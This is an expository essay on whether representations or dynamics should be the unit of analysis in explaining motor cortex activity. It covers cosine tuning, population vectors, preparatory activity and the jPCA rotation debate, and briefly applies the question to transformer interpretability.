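# Representations or dynamics as the unit of analysis for understanding model cognition

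## States, representations, dynamics and circuits

In the study of brains and artificial neural networks, the unit of analysis is the kind of object researchers use to build their explanations. Neuroscientists have debated for decades whether that unit should be representations or dynamics. A representation is a pattern of activity that carries information about something and that the system uses to stand for that thing. Dynamics is the rule by which current activity and outside input determine the activity at the next moment. The dispute has been sharpest over the motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps produce voluntary movement. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside AI models, now face a similar choice. They can describe a language model by what its internal activity stands for, by the path that activity follows, or by its circuits, which are sets of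 components and connections that together carry out a computation.

### States and what they stand for

All of these descriptions start from the same data. Suppose electrodes record a hundred neurons in a monkey's brain, and an experimenter counts how often each neuron fires in a window of perhaps 10 milliseconds. The hundred counts are the state of the population, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The counts change a little from one window to the next, so the point moves, and its path over a second is called a trajectory. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) add in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* that fewer than a hundred axes are usually enough. In many brain areas, ten to twenty dimensions, computed from the activity of all the neurons, can capture about 95 percent of the variation.

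The older way to interpret such recordings is to study each neuron's tuning, which is how its firing rate depends on an outside variable such as the direction of hand movement. *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2012) expresses this idea as r_n(t) = f_n(param1(t), param2(t), …), where r_n(t) is the firing rate of neuron n at time t and the parameters are variables such as hand velocity or target position at that time.

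A neural response needs more than tuning to a feature to count as a representation of it. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who looks at apples and chooses whether to eat them, while some neural response increases for ripe ones. That response is sensitive to ripeness. They measure sensitivity as I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature s that the response r removes. A value of 0 means the response carries no information about ripeness, and 1 means that one could infer ripeness from it without error. But if all the ripe apples in the experiment were red, the response may have been tracking colour. Testing a variety that stays green when ripe would help tell the two apart. A good candidate is also specific, meaning that most of its variation comes from ripeness, and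 invariant, meaning that the colour of the packaging does not affect it. It should also be functional, meaning that later processing uses it. Activity that spills over into a neighbouring area may carry plenty of information about ripeness without contributing to the decision.

### The rule of change

A dynamical description starts from the population as a whole. In a simple form the rule reads

dx/dt = f(x) + u(t)

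where x is the state, dx/dt its rate of change, f a function of the state alone, and u(t) the input from outside. Vyas and colleagues explain it with a pendulum, whose state consists of a position and a velocity. One needs both, since a pendulum at the bottom of its swing may be going either way; given both, the law of motion fixes the rest of the swing. One can draw that law as a field of arrows, one at each point of the state space, and every swing follows the arrows from wherever it began. A push with a finger is an input. While it lasts the state departs from the arrows, and afterwards it follows them again. Change that f produces on its own is autonomous, and change that u imposes is input-driven.

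The next example has two neurons that receive no input. Their firing rates, x1 and x2, are measured relative to each neuron's baseline, so −1 means firing below the resting level. The rates follow dx/dt = Mx, where the matrix M has the rows (0, −w) and (w, 0), so dx1/dt = −w·x2 and dx2/dt = w·x1. Neuron 2's rate rises when neuron 1 is above baseline, and neuron 1's rate falls when neuron 2 is above baseline. For the state to rotate twice a second (2 Hz), w must be 2π × 2, or about 12.6 radians per second.

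One movement starts at (1, 0), with neuron 1 above baseline and neuron 2 at baseline. Neuron 2 therefore begins to rise, and as it rises it pulls neuron 1 down. The exact solution is x1 = cos(wt) and x2 = sin(wt), which traces a circle. A full turn takes 500 ms, so after 125 ms the state has reached (0, 1). Another movement starts at (0, 1), follows the same rule and reaches (−1, 0) in the same time.

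| Time | Movement A | Movement B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 125 ms | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 250 ms | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 375 ms | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The speed is realistic. Churchland and colleagues used jPCA, which fits a purely rotational rule to neural population activity, and found speeds between 8.8 and 13.5 radians per second in two reaching monkeys. However, the real rotations lasted only one to one and a half turns.

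The circle in this example is a manifold, a curve or surface of few dimensions on which states lie inside a larger space. The point (0, 0) is a fixed point, because Mx is zero there, so the state doesn't change. A state is an attractor if nearby states return to it. Here they circle (0, 0) forever, so it is not an attractor. Replacing each zero in M with a small negative number would make the paths spiral inward, and (0, 0) would become an attractor.

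### The same numbers, described by tuning and by rule

Suppose that in movement A the hand sets off to the right and curves upward, and that in movement B it sets off upward and curves to the left, both at constant speed. Neuron 1's firing rate matches the hand's rightward velocity at every moment, and neuron 2's matches its upward velocity. On a tuning account, the state turns because the hand turns. *A Dynamical Basis Set for Generating Reaches* (Churchland and Cunningham, 2014) writes the general form of this account as x = g(v), where the state x is a function of hand velocity v, and this form fits the example perfectly.

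A dynamical explanation can leave out the hand. M and the two starting points generate every number in the table, and A and B differ only in their starting points. Neither neuron needs a fixed preference for one of the movements. Neuron 1 fires more in A at first, but at 187.5 ms it starts to fire more in B and does so for the next quarter of a second. Neuron 2 switches from firing more in B to firing more in A at 62.5 ms. If the hand's path had not happened to match the circle, the movement each neuron seemed to prefer would have depended on when one looked. Churchland and colleagues write that, on the dynamical view, neurons display tuning "only incidentally".

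M can also be described as a circuit. If its entries are read as connections, neuron 1 excites neuron 2, and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1 just as strongly. That reading is harmless with two neurons, but with real recordings the axes are weighted sums over many neurons. Churchland and colleagues leave open whether a rotation of the population state reflects any such pattern in the wiring.

The tuning account and the rule both fit the whole table, so the table can't distinguish them. They make different predictions for a new movement, C, in which the hand sets off upward and curves to the right. If the neurons stand for hand velocity, the state must go from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Under the rule, every state at (0, 1) goes to (−1, 0), whatever the hand is doing. More generally, if the rule is complete, two movements that pass through the same state must continue alike. A purely representational account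 does not require this, because the outside variable determines the state and can change in any way. But if x = g(v), the same velocity must always come with the same state, which a rule of the form dx/dt = f(x) does not imply.

Experimenters can check both requirements. Physiologists use the term trajectory tangling for cases where similar states have very different rates of change, as happens where two paths cross. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* gives this definition and explains that a network that generates its own patterns can withstand noise only if it avoids tangling. Near a crossing, a small disturbance could put the state on the wrong path. Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2025), in *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, analysed recordings made while a monkey turned a hand pedal. Neural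 paths that passed near one another ran in similar directions, as a rule of motion would require. At some moments, the hand had nearly the same position and speed but the neural states were far apart, which is hard to reconcile with x = g(v).

This result is awkward for the tuning view but hardly fatal. Perkins and colleagues themselves worry that they may have compared the neurons with the wrong behavioural variables, and a defender of tuning can always propose another one. A defender of the dynamical view can similarly question whether the measurements were complete. If two paths did cross and then separate, the inputs u(t) might have differed, or the electrodes might have missed neurons whose activity would have distinguished the two states.

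### The transformer and its two orders

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, also has states, and an experimenter can read every number in them. The model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open model that Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, studied, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model, and each layer computes something and adds the result to what was there:

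h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l), context)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position after l layers, f_l is the contribution of the next layer, and the context consists of the vectors at earlier positions. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself; layers read from it and write to it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

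The 4,096 entries are a worse place to look for tuning than neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate the weight matrices that read from it and write to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. But this would change the tuning of individual entries. A direction in the space, meaning a line along which some concept is supposed to vary, survives the rotation because it turns with everything else.

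Depth is one candidate for the role of time. Subtracting h(l) from both sides of the update gives the change over one layer, much as dx/dt gives the rate of change at an instant. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats the update as a single step of a differential equation, with the layer number as time. Fernando and Guitchounts likewise treat the residual stream as a dynamical system that evolves over the layers. Unlike in the two-neuron system, however, the update rule changes at each step, because every layer has its own weights (hence the subscript on f_l). The system also runs for few steps, since models have between 6 and about 100 layers.

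Steps can also be counted along the text. The model picks a next token, appends it, and runs all its layers again on the longer text. Farid treats this as a separate system whose state is all the text so far: s(n+1) = (s(n), y(n+1)), where y(n+1) is the new token. Because the text only grows, this system can never return to an earlier state, so loops or attractors in it have to be defined over the most recent tokens. Farid also counts training as a clock, but the weights of a finished model stay fixed while it generates text. A 500-token reply from Llama 3.1 8B takes 500 steps of text, each containing 32 steps of depth.

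Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, distinguish vertical trajectories, which follow one token up through the layers, from horizontal trajectories, which stay at one layer and follow the newest token as the text grows. Two researchers studying "the trajectory" of the same model on the same prompt can therefore be studying paths that share at most one vector.

Researchers have tried to explain how these models think using several of the objects above. Many look for a direction that corresponds to a concept, such as the truth of a statement. *Representations in Motion* (2026) notes that researchers typically extract these directions at one fixed layer, and follows them from layer to layer instead. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) objects that static vectors from isolated layers leave out how the computation unfolds. Elhage and colleagues trace circuits, as paths through the model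 that start and end at tokens. Researchers also disagree about the word "feature", the usual name for a unit of meaning inside a model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it used for single neurons, directions, the nodes of a circuit, and entries in the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activity as a sum of a few such entries. The paper attributes this ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

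## Tuning and dynamics as accounts of the motor cortex

The tuning account of the motor cortex began with muscle force. In the 1960s the physiologist Edward Evarts recorded single neurons in awake monkeys making push and pull movements. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982) summarise his findings in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements and Cell Discharge*. Firing changed in step with the start of a movement, often rose for one direction and fell for the other, and varied with muscle force. Later studies found the relation to force most clearly in neurons that probably connect directly to the spinal cells driving the muscles, as one would expect if the cortex commands force.

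### Cosine tuning and the population vector

Two opposite directions are too few to show how a neuron's firing varies with direction. Georgopoulos and colleagues therefore trained four monkeys to move a light handle from the centre of a board to one of eight lamps, set 45 degrees apart on a circle. They studied 323 neurons that were active in the task, and in 241 of them (about 75 percent) the firing rate varied in an orderly way with direction. Each of these neurons fired most for movements in one preferred direction and gradually less as movements pointed further away from it. For about three quarters of the 241, a cosine fitted the decline:

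D = b + c·cos(θ − θ₀)

Here D is the firing rate during a movement in direction θ, θ₀ is the preferred direction, b is the mean rate over all directions, and c is the rise above that mean at the preferred direction. The relation already held before the muscles became active, about 80 ms before the hand moved, so the movement itself can't have caused it.

Suppose a neuron has b = 20 and c = 10 spikes per second and prefers rightward movements (θ₀ = 0°). It fires at 30 spikes per second for rightward movements, 10 for leftward movements, and 20 for movements straight up or down. A rate of 25 fits a movement either 60° above rightward or 60° below, so this neuron's rate alone doesn't determine the direction. Georgopoulos and colleagues found almost no neurons that responded to only one of the eight directions. They suggested that many neurons with overlapping tuning curves produce a movement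 together, but left open how they do so.

*Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets in three-dimensional space* (1988) gives a rule for combining them. Each neuron contributes an arrow along its own preferred direction, with a length proportional to the change in its firing rate. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

P = Σ (Dᵢ − bᵢ)·Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the preferred direction of neuron i. Four neurons are enough to see it work. Let each have b = 20 and c = 10, and let the hand move at 30° above rightward.

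| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from mean | Contribution (rightward, upward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.66 | +8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 90° | 25.00 | +5.00 | (0, 5.00) |
| 180° | 11.34 | −8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 270° | 15.00 | −5.00 | (0, 5.00) |

The contributions add up to (17.32, 10), which points at exactly 30°. The neuron that prefers leftward movements fires less, which gives its arrow a negative length and makes it point right. This result depends on the preferred directions being evenly spread. A second neuron that prefers 0° would shift the sum to about 21°.

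In recordings from monkeys, the population vector points in the direction of a movement well before the movement begins. It also tracks movements that keep changing direction. In *Motor cortical activity during drawing movements*, monkeys traced spirals with a finger, and the population vector reproduced the whole path. The neural signal led the finger by more time where the path was more curved, so a tuning account with one fixed delay would not have been enough. *Motor directional tuning across brain areas* goes furthest in treating direction as a fundamental variable. It describes an experiment in which monkeys produced pulses of force without moving, while steady loads acted on them from various sides. The population vector pointed along the net force of the pulse. If the same code works when no limb moves, defenders of the tuning account can argue that the motor cortex encodes spatial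 direction itself, regardless of what the arm is doing.

Engineers have used similar relations to build decoders, which turn neural activity into the movement of a cursor or a prosthetic arm. Their success is strong evidence that the activity carries information about movement. But by the criteria of Pohl and colleagues, a representation also has to be functional, meaning that later processing uses it. A decoder can work even if the spinal cord computes nothing like a population vector. Decoders also do not have to assume tuning. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* describes some that fit a dynamical system to the recorded activity.

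### One neuron, many variables

Motor cortical activity correlated with force, direction and much else, so it was hard to tell which of these the neurons encoded. By 1978 one experiment had found roughly equal shares of neurons related to muscle activity, hand position and the direction of the intended movement. Fetz and Cheney (1987) write that researchers soon recognised that a neuron's covariation with force, or with any other movement parameter, was inconclusive evidence.

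One reason is that a muscle's pull depends on its length and on how fast it is shortening, as well as on the command it receives. To produce a given force at the hand, the command must compensate for both, so it must vary with the arm's position and velocity. Todorov's *Direct cortical control of muscle activation in voluntary arm movements* uses this fact in a model where the cortex simply drives muscles, yet its activity correlates with the motion of the hand. An experimenter who inferred from those correlations that the cortex controls hand motion would credit it with a more abstract kind of control than it has in the model. This weakens the inference from "the firing rate follows hand velocity" to "the neuron represents hand velocity". It doesn't refute tuning as such, since one could still say that the neurons represent muscle commands.

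Neural activity before a movement raised a further difficulty. In a delayed-reach task, a monkey sees the target but must wait for a signal before reaching, and many neurons in the motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex are active during the wait. Researchers commonly assumed that this preparatory activity was a weaker version of the movement activity, below the threshold for moving. If so, a neuron that is most active for rightward reaches while the arm moves should also be most active for them during the wait.

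Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2010), in *Cortical Preparatory Activity*, tested in three monkeys whether neurons have the same preferences during preparation and movement. For each neuron, they measured the average firing rate for every type of reach, once during the wait before the movement and once around the movement itself, and correlated the two sets of rates. This method doesn't require a theory of what the neuron is tuned for. The average correlations in the four data sets were 0.21, 0.19, 0.06 and 0.13. Some neurons kept their preferences, some reversed them, and most fell in between. When the researchers compared preparation with single moments later on, the correlation began to fall about 200 ms before the movement and was close to zero when the movement started.

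The 2010 results suggest why earlier studies that averaged over whole populations seemed to support the threshold idea. Averaging cancels the many unrelated preferences and leaves the slight agreement. A tuning theorist could still reply, for example, that preparatory activity may represent the endpoint of the reach and movement activity its velocity, with unrelated preferences in the two periods.

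### Preparation as an initial state

Churchland, the neuroscientist Krishna Shenoy and their colleagues proposed instead that preparation puts the population of neurons into a particular state, and that activity during movement develops from that state under a rule common to all reaches. On this account, a neuron's firing rate during preparation helps set the starting state, and its rate during movement depends on how the whole population changes from there, so there is no reason to expect the two rates to show similar tuning.

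To compare this with the alternatives, Churchland and colleagues generalised the preferred direction. They fitted each neuron's preparatory rate by

rate ≈ b + g·(s · p)

where s is a list of numbers describing the reach, p is an arrow of length 1 in the space of those numbers, and g is a gain. If s holds the horizontal and vertical direction of the hand, this is cosine tuning again. But s can hold anything. They tried endpoints, initial velocity, peak speed, the shape of the path, and summaries of muscle activity. They also tried a description that makes no reference to the arm: how strongly each of a few common patterns appeared in the movement activity of the other neurons. Each fit had to predict a reach left out of the fitting, so a longer list had no automatic advantage.

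The neural description did best in nearly every comparison. It kept 94 to 97 percent of its performance even when the patterns covered only the period after movement onset, by which time a single neuron's preparatory and movement preferences were almost unrelated.

A linear rule produces both of those results, though they look contradictory. In a linear system, doubling the starting state doubles the whole pattern that follows, and adding two starting states adds their patterns. So the starting rate of one neuron sets the strength of a particular pattern across the population, even though that neuron's later rate may go up or down. Churchland and colleagues simulated two units whose state moved in a circle, much like the earlier two-neuron example, from 25 starting points. The average correlation between a unit's starting rate and its later activity was only 0.08, although the two units'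 starting rates together completely determined that activity.

The comparison depends on which variables Churchland and colleagues tested. If activity in both periods represents features of movement that nobody has measured, a description built from neural activity would still fit best, because it contains those features. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that for some individual neurons, one of the other descriptions fit better.

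Vyas and colleagues note that monkeys given more time to prepare react faster, and that electrically stimulating the cortex during the wait delays the reaction. Both effects suggest that preparation matters, but they fit the threshold account as well as the dynamical one, because activity that starts closer to the threshold would cross it sooner. The accounts are easier to tell apart by how they explain why the arm stays still during preparation. On the threshold account, preparatory activity is too weak to move it. On a dynamical account, the activity can be strong, provided it lies in a direction that doesn't drive the muscles.

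Suppose a muscle responds to n₁ + n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the changes in two neurons' firing rates. If n₁ is 10 and n₂ is −10 during preparation for a movement, the sum is zero and the muscle's command doesn't change. Such cancelling changes make up the null space of the readout. Vyas and colleagues cite recordings in which neural activity was mostly in the null space during preparation and mostly outside it during movement.

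Preparation seems to occur even when monkeys aren't made to wait before reaching. One group reported that monkeys could bypass the usual preparatory state when there was no delay. But a later study, in which monkeys also reached for moving targets or chose for themselves when to start, concluded that the same preparatory process still occurs and can be very quick.

### jPCA, step by step

If neural activity during movement follows from a starting state under a shared rule, it should be possible to look for that rule. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues looked for it with jPCA, the method that fits a purely rotational rule. They looked for rotation because animals from leeches to monkeys generate rhythmic movements with oscillating neural activity, and an oscillation seen in a suitable plane is a rotation.

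Spike counts on a single trial are noisy, so the researchers first averaged each neuron's firing over many repeats of the same reach, discarding the few trials in which the hand strayed from its usual path. They smoothed the averages and scaled them so that a few very active neurons would not dominate. They then took 200 ms of activity, sampled every 10 ms, starting just before the rapid change in activity that precedes the movement.

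Next they subtracted, for each neuron and each moment, its mean rate over all the types of reach. If there were only two reaches, and a neuron fired at 30 spikes per second in one and 50 in the other, the subtraction would leave −10 and +10. Without this step, the largest patterns may be ones that every reach shares. The paths would then look alike, and repeats of one path give little evidence about a rule. After the subtraction, the paths start in different places, so one can see whether a single rule fits them all.

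The third step uses principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation. Churchland and colleagues kept the top six, so each state became a list of six numbers. In a space with a hundred axes, one might find a rotation by luck. Keeping only six reduces this risk because any rotation must lie among the strongest patterns in the data.

They then estimated dx/dt from the difference between neighbouring time points and looked for the matrix M that best satisfies

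dx/dt = Mx

for all moments and all reaches at once. They fitted this twice, once with any M allowed and once with M skew-symmetric. A matrix is skew-symmetric if Mᵀ = −M, which means that the entry in row i and column j is always minus the entry in row j and column i, and that the diagonal is zero. A six-by-six matrix has 36 free entries, and a skew-symmetric one only 15.

This forces rotation because the velocity Mx is always at right angles to the line from the origin to the state x. The dot product x · Mx is a sum of terms xᵢMᵢⱼxⱼ, and it equals zero because each term cancels against xⱼMⱼᵢxᵢ, which has the same size and the opposite sign. The squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2x · dx/dt, which is therefore also zero, so the state can only turn. In two dimensions, if M has rows (0, −10) and (10, 0) and the state is (3, 4), the velocity is (−40, 30), and the dot product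 is 3 × (−40) + 4 × 30 = 0.

In six dimensions, the motion splits into rotations in up to three separate planes, each at its own speed. M is skew-symmetric, so its eigenvalues come in pairs, +iω and −iω, where ω is the speed of one rotation in radians per second. The last step is to project the six-dimensional states onto the plane of the pair with the largest ω. By convention, the plots show the net rotation as anticlockwise. This orientation is set for all reaches together, so a reach that rotated the other way would appear clockwise.

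jPCA always returns a plane, because every data set has some best skew-symmetric fit. So the existence of a plane proves nothing. One has to ask how much of the activity lies in it, whether different reaches turn the same way, and how much the fit loses by forbidding everything except rotation.

### The nine data sets of 2012

Churchland and colleagues analysed 469 single-neuron recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. Electrode arrays in two of the monkeys supplied another 364 simultaneous recordings, some from single neurons and some from small groups. The recordings formed nine data sets, each with 27 to 108 types of reach. Two monkeys made straight reaches at instructed speeds. The other two made both straight reaches and reaches that curved clockwise or anticlockwise around barriers on a screen.

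In every data set, the neural state rotated the same way for all reaches, including reaches in opposite directions and reaches with opposite curves. Its path depended on its position at the end of preparation. The leading plane accounted for 28 percent of the variance on average, nearly as much as the 29 percent for the second and third principal components together, which PCA selects for their share of variance. The state usually rotated in two or three planes, at a different speed in each, and these planes together accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the variance.

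These shares describe only the activity that differs between reaches, because the second step of jPCA removes the activity common to all of them. Rotations are therefore a prominent part of what distinguishes one reach from another. But according to Vyas and colleagues, the common activity is the largest component of the population response during arm movements. It appears after the go signal and seems to release the state from preparation into rotation.

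To test whether tuned neurons could have produced the same picture, the researchers simulated two tuning models for each data set, using the monkeys' real hand movements and matching the number of neurons, firing rates, trial counts and noise. In the velocity model, each neuron had a preferred direction and also responded to speed. In the more complicated model, neurons responded to a weighted sum of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), a mixture meant to resemble muscle activity. Its neurons' firing rates rose and fell several times, as those of real neurons do.

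Neither model produced consistent rotations, nor did recordings from the monkeys' muscles. Activity that rises and falls isn't enough for a rotation, which needs two patterns that stay about a quarter of a cycle apart in every reach, as a sine and a cosine do. In the real neural data, the skew-symmetric M fitted nearly as well as the best unrestricted M, while in both tuning models it did much worse. The ratio of the two fits measures how far rotation dominates among linear rules, but it doesn't establish that a linear rule captures most of the change in activity.

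Under most tuning accounts, the neural pattern should run faster when the arm moves faster. But in both monkeys that were instructed how fast to reach, the leading rotation turned about 10% more slowly for fast reaches than for slow ones. The rotations for fast reaches were mainly larger. This is probably the hardest result to explain with a simple velocity code, because it contradicts a prediction that seemed obvious beforehand.

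Churchland and colleagues built a model to show how a rotating state could produce a reach that isn't rhythmic. The model had two rotations, which in one data set fit best at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second. Their speeds were the same for all reaches, and only their starting amplitudes and phases differed. Adding one output from each rotation reproduced the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across data sets. The muscle's activity did not itself rotate, so the model shows how internal rotations can drive a non-rotating output. The high correlations are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, because the model had five free parameters for each reach (two amplitudes, two phases and an offset) to fit one short muscle trace.

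The case against the two simulated models is strong, but it is weaker against tuning in general, since a richer set of variables might include the quarter-cycle pairs that these models lacked. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* also argues, against the dynamical account, that any population whose neurons fire in a consistent sequence will appear to rotate.

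### From reaching to computation in general

The 2012 claim concerned one kind of movement and a simple rule. In a review the following year, Shenoy, Maneesh Sahani and Churchland asked more broadly how the present population response determines the future one. Researchers had spent decades fitting tuning curves and decoding movements without agreeing on a framework. The review's question applies to any brain area, whether or not its activity rotates.

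In 2020, Vyas and colleagues gave the programme its general name, computation through neural population dynamics. On their account, a population performs sensory, cognitive or motor computations through the way its state evolves. They also generalised the 2012 equation, dx/dt = f(x) + u, in which an input could only add to the state's rate of change. Their review uses dx/dt = f(x, u), which lets an input change how that rate depends on the state. In dx/dt = (u − 1)x, for example, every state shrinks towards zero when u is held at 0, but every nonzero state moves away from zero when u is held at 2. A slowly changing input of this kind can act as a context, so that one network performs different computations at different times.

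A nonlinear rule with many neurons is hard to write down, so the review recommends learning it with a recurrent neural network, an artificial network whose current state helps determine its next one. Researchers can train the network to reproduce recordings or to perform the same task as the animal, then study it as a stand-in for the brain. They usually start by finding its fixed points. Near a fixed point, even a complicated rule is almost linear, so they can work out whether states there decay, grow or rotate.

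In a 2015 study that Vyas and colleagues discuss, researchers trained recurrent networks to turn simple preparatory inputs into the muscle activity of a reach. When the training favoured simple solutions, the networks developed low-dimensional oscillations and resembled the motor cortex in both single units and population patterns, though nobody had fitted them to neural data. This supports the dynamical account better than the two-rotation model does, because the rotations emerged from training. It shows that rotation is a natural solution to the task, but not whether the brain uses it for the same reason.

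Researchers also looked for rotations in other species, brain areas and tasks. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements in people with ALS* applied the analysis to two people with ALS, a paralysing disease, who moved a cursor to eight targets with a finger on a touchpad. Vyas and colleagues count it among the studies that found rotation-like activity, and cite a similar finding in human motor cortex during speech. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* lists uses of jPCA in the monkey's visual, prefrontal and parietal cortex, in the auditory cortex of mice, and in tasks such as estimating a time interval or making a decision. In *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex during reaching*, Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018) used dynamics to compare brain areas. If different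 computations need different dynamics, then comparing the dynamics of two areas with similar-looking neurons may reveal that the areas do different jobs.

The wider claim is also harder to prove wrong. Recurrent networks can approximate practically any rule, so fitting one successfully is weak evidence that a dynamical description was the right choice. Churchland and colleagues had already conceded in 2010 that the dynamical view "in some sense has to be true" even if the tuning view is also true. If preparatory activity represents the endpoint and movement activity represents muscle commands, some process must still turn one into the other. Under the tuning view, they expected that process to be complicated and nonlinear, whereas their own proposal needed only a roughly linear rule, and they could test this difference.

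Experiments can prove specific claims about the rule false, and one experiment in mice tested such a claim. Vyas and colleagues report that activity in a motor area of the mouse's frontal cortex moves, during the wait before a movement, towards one of two stable fixed points, one for each possible direction. The experimenters disturbed the activity with light. Usually the state returned to the fixed point it had been approaching, as it should if that point is an attractor. Occasionally it crossed to the other one, and the mouse then moved in the wrong direction.

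## What the rotations prove and what they do not

The rotations reported in 2012 ruled out two simulated tuning models. Whether they also support a dynamical account depends on what else could produce them. In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* (2019), Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues argued that very simple activity could. They used public recordings from Churchland and colleagues, which covered 218 neurons in one monkey and 108 types of reach. When they sorted the neurons by when each one's average firing rate peaked, activity moved down the list like a wave. The neurons peaked in roughly the same order from one reach to the next.

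### Rotations from a firing sequence

A consistent firing order is enough to make the state rotate. In the earlier two-neuron example, neuron 1 peaks a quarter of a cycle before neuron 2, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Lebedev and colleagues split the recorded neurons into early, middle and late groups, plotted the groups' average rates against one another, and got a similar curved path for each reach. When they shuffled the data by assigning each neuron's responses to the wrong reaches, the paths hardly changed.

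They also simulated 218 neurons that fired one after another, each in a single bump. The height of the bump was random for each neuron on each reach, so the neurons had no tuning. At first jPCA returned noise. When the researchers made the whole wave start later in half of the reaches, jPCA returned circles. When all the neurons peaked together, it returned no circles, even with different starting times.

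The noise came from the step in which jPCA subtracts each neuron's mean over all reaches. This removes a wave that is much the same in every reach, but part of the wave remains if the reaches differ even in a simple way. Suppose two neurons trace a circle of radius 1 in half of the reaches and 0.5 in the rest, so that the mean has a radius of 0.75. Subtracting the mean changes the starting states from (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) to (0.25, 0) and (−0.25, 0). A quarter of a cycle later they are at (0, 0.25) and (0, −0.25). The reaches now start on opposite sides and turn the same way, as they did in 2012. The rule dx/dt = Mx would produce these numbers from two starting states, but so would a fixed firing sequence that another brain area triggers more strongly for some reaches than for others.

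### Telling delayed tuning from a shared rule

In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016), Michaels, Dann and Scherberger had already found that velocity tuning can produce rotations too. The delay between a neuron's activity and the hand's velocity varies from neuron to neuron, with a standard deviation of about 70 ms in earlier recordings, and the tuning models of 2012 had left out this variation. Michaels and colleagues simulated 200 cosine-tuned neurons in reaches to 13 targets and gave each neuron its own delay. With these delays, the purely rotational rule fitted 79 percent as well as the best unrestricted linear rule, compared with 77 percent in a real monkey's motor cortex. The rotations became much stronger once the delays were spread more widely in time than each neuron's burst of activity.

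Both groups agree that delays between neurons are enough for jPCA to find rotations. Michaels and colleagues still favoured the dynamical account, because they also tested whether the rotations depended on which response belonged to which reach. For each neuron separately, they randomly reassigned its responses to other reaches. Then they swapped pairs of reaches within single neurons thousands of times, keeping a swap only if it brought the covariances between neurons closer to those of the original data, until the match exceeded 95 percent. Each neuron keeps its own time courses, so the delays between neurons remain. But in a dynamical system each reach has its own starting state, which sets the size and phase of the rotation for all neurons together, and the shuffling breaks that shared relationship.

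For the velocity model with delays, the scrambled data fitted a rotation better than the original data did in 71 percent of 1,000 runs of the procedure, so the model's rotations didn't depend on how the reaches were organised. The figure was less than 0.1 percent for a simulated dynamical system and for the monkey's motor cortex. It was 9 percent for a richer tuning model, whose neurons also responded to position, acceleration and jerk. That is not far above the usual 5 percent threshold, and a more elaborate tuning model might fall below it.

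Lebedev and colleagues object that permutations like these can make data unsuitable for jPCA. Shuffling may leave the reaches so alike that subtracting their average removes the wave, and jPCA then returns noise although the neurons still fire in order, as happened with their own shuffled data. This is a good objection to plain shuffling, which destroyed the rotations in both of Michaels and colleagues' simulations. It is weaker against the version that matches covariances, because jPCA did find rotations in the scrambled tuning model there, so that procedure doesn't prevent jPCA from finding rotations in general.

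The two groups also disagree about what needs explaining. Lebedev and colleagues consider the main finding to be the firing order shared by all reaches, and call subtracting the mean across reaches arbitrary. Churchland and colleagues needed that subtraction to ask whether the same rule governs how activity evolves from different starting states. Lebedev and colleagues have shown that a jPCA plot alone can't answer this question, but they haven't shown that the differences in motor cortex activity between reaches lack the organisation that Michaels and colleagues tested for.

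In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham published a more general test of whether simpler features of the data could explain the rotations. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues, 2021) lists these features as broad tuning, activity that changes smoothly over time, and patterns that many neurons share. The test compares the recordings with a null model, which consists of random data sets that contain only these features and have the same covariances as the recordings. If the recordings fit a rotational rule better than nearly all of the random sets, the simpler features can't account for the fit. Elsayed and Cunningham found that the motor cortex recordings did fit better.

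*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* (2016) uses another test, which doesn't involve rotations. It compares how many basic patterns are needed to describe a recording across neurons and across conditions, where a condition is one type of reach or one visual stimulus. If the responses reflect a few outside variables, fewer patterns are needed across neurons, because every neuron is a mixture of the same few signals. If the responses follow a linear rule, fewer are needed across conditions, because each condition's whole response is a mixture of a few responses, weighted by its starting state. All the recordings from the primary visual cortex needed fewer patterns across neurons, and all those from the motor cortex needed fewer across conditions. Among existing models of the motor cortex, only dynamical ones reproduced the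 motor cortex result.

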